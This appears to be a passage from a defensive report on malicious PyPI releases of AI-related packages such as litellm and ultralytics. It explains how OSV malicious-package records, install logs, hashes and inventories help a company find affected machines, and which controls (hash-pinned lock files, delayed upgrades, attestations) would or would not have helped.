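PyPI administrators can quarantine a suspicious package, which stops people from easily installing it while the administrators investigate. They then delete the harmful files. Neither step removes copies that companies already have. Mistral AI tells users to check lock files, caches, container images and private package mirrors as well as installed packages.

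OSV has a separate collection of records for malicious packages, with identifiers that begin with "MAL". These records usually list exact versions, and some include hashes of the harmful files or the addresses the malware contacts. They can appear long before a CVE record. An attacker published a malicious release, guardrails-ai 0.10.1, at about 01:00 UTC on 12 May, and OSV's MAL record is dated less than five hours later. GitHub's reviewed advisory followed on 19 May. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* shows that NVD received the CVE record only on 5 June, so a scanner that relied on NVD would have missed the release for more than three weeks.

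Other malicious releases may never get a CVE. The Python advisory for LiteLLM's March releases lists a MAL record as its only alias, and the one for Ultralytics lists no CVE either. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness, which doesn't easily describe code that is itself the attack. The retailer should check that its scanner uses the MAL records, since a tool can search OSV's ordinary advisories but omit these records.

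These records contain mistakes. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) covers every ultralytics version from 8.3.41 up to the fix in 8.3.47, including 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, which PyPI doesn't list as compromised. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) describes the malware in litellm 1.107.0, then reproduces a note from Amazon, whose scanner found nothing harmful in the same version. LiteLLM has confirmed the compromise, so Amazon's note is wrong about the release as a whole, though the scanner may have examined a different file.

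The same MAL record covers LiteLLM's March and October releases. If an engineer set a scanner in March to ignore that record's identifier because the company had checked its machines, the scanner might also have hidden the October match.

### Finding out whether the company was affected

Suppose the retailer has a test job that installs litellm without specifying a version. On 24 March the job runs at 11:00 UTC on a temporary build machine and installs the malicious version 1.82.8. The machine is deleted twenty minutes later, and the next day's job installs a clean version. The assistant doesn't use litellm, so none of the retailer's three inventories lists the package. But the attacker may have every password the job could read, perhaps including the one for publishing the retailer's container images.

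A current inventory of the product can't reveal this. The retailer needs some further records:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Install time | Whether a machine installed the package while a harmful version was online |
| Exact version and file hash | Which file the machine received |
| Package index | Whether the file came from PyPI, PyTorch's index or a private mirror |
| Past inventories, including those of build machines | What was on a machine before somebody upgraded or deleted it |

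Python's package metadata doesn't include an install time, so a later scan can't recover it reliably. The easiest solution is to record it during installation. pip can write a report that lists each package's version, download address and hash, and the build system can store that report with the date and the machine's name.

The index matters most in a case like torchtriton, where the official package and the malicious one had the same name. If a package came from an index other than PyPI, its purl should include that index's address. If an inventory recorded every Python package as coming from PyPI, the official copy of torchtriton would look like the malicious one.

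An inventory normally holds the hash of a whole wheel, which won't match a published hash of a file inside it. PyTorch published the hash of one program inside the torchtriton package, and OSV's record for the October LiteLLM release gives hashes of three files inside the wheel. An engineer can compare these with the hashes of the files in a saved copy of the environment, or in the unpacked wheel if the company kept it.

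A company without an inventory may be able to use old build logs to check whether it installed a malicious release. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts from its users that search GitHub and GitLab job logs for the two bad versions. It told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check, a wider window than either estimate of when those versions were online. Searching the logs works only if a company still has them and they include version numbers.

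If the retailer finds a match, it should isolate the machine and replace every credential the machine could read. Deleting the package isn't enough, because the March malware installed a background service disguised as system telemetry, and the October malware fetched new code from the attacker every hour.

### Whether an AI BOM could have prevented the attacks

An AI BOM would not have stopped the first installations of any of these releases. A company usually makes the BOM after installing the software, when the malware may already have run. Even in a BOM made beforehand, the new version would have looked harmless because nobody had reported it yet. In the March attack on LiteLLM, PyPI received its first report one hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

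A company can set its build system to reject any package with a malicious-package record, which helps block copies left in caches and mirrors. But the record for mistralai appeared only after PyPI had removed the release, so this check would not have protected people who downloaded it from PyPI.

An inventory of LiteLLM's own components wouldn't have shown how the attackers got in. Trivy was a build tool, not part of the finished package, and the October attack began with an unrevoked key. Companies need other controls to prevent malicious packages from being installed, but an AI BOM can help them find affected machines quickly, which matters when attackers start testing stolen passwords the same day.

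**Lock files with hashes.** If the retailer's lock file specifies litellm 1.82.6 and its hash, the installer won't switch to 1.82.8 or accept a different file. LiteLLM credits pinned versions with protecting its official container image in March. The output of "pip freeze" gives less protection because it contains no hashes. A team that regenerated its lock file during those two and a half hours could still have locked in the malicious version, along with a matching hash.

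**Delayed upgrades.** An installer can ignore releases younger than, say, three days, which gives researchers time to find malware. The installer uv has such a setting, and pip's developers planned one for version 26.1. A three-day delay would have avoided every harmful release in the table except torchtriton, which may have been available for five days.

The delay also holds back security fixes. PyPI recommends combining it with vulnerability scanning so that urgent fixes can skip the wait. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate let security fixes skip it by default. The delay to fixes often matters less than it seems to. Ray's fix, for example, had been available for about nine months when CISA set its three-day deadline, so a short delay would have made no difference.

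A delay in pip doesn't cover container images, so a server that downloads the image tagged "latest" could still have received the October malware. The retailer should specify each image by its hash, since a tag can later point to a different image.

A publishing attestation is a signed statement of which build process published a file. PyPI can create one when a project uses Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived credentials. Ultralytics' second pair of malicious releases had no attestations because the attacker used an old upload token. An installer that required attestations could have rejected both releases.

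The first pair of malicious Ultralytics releases had valid attestations, which correctly showed that the files came from the project's own build process. The attacker had corrupted that process. Ultralytics' chief executive claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's signing, but Socket calls that claim unfounded. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March, yet in October it acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware.

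Comparing a package with its public source code might have caught more of these releases. The projects' GitHub repositories did not contain the malicious code found in ultralytics and litellm 1.107.0, and SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) found no source version labeled 2.4.6 for mistralai. The comparison takes work because a build can legitimately add files such as compiled libraries. It would also miss malware that an attacker put in the public repository.
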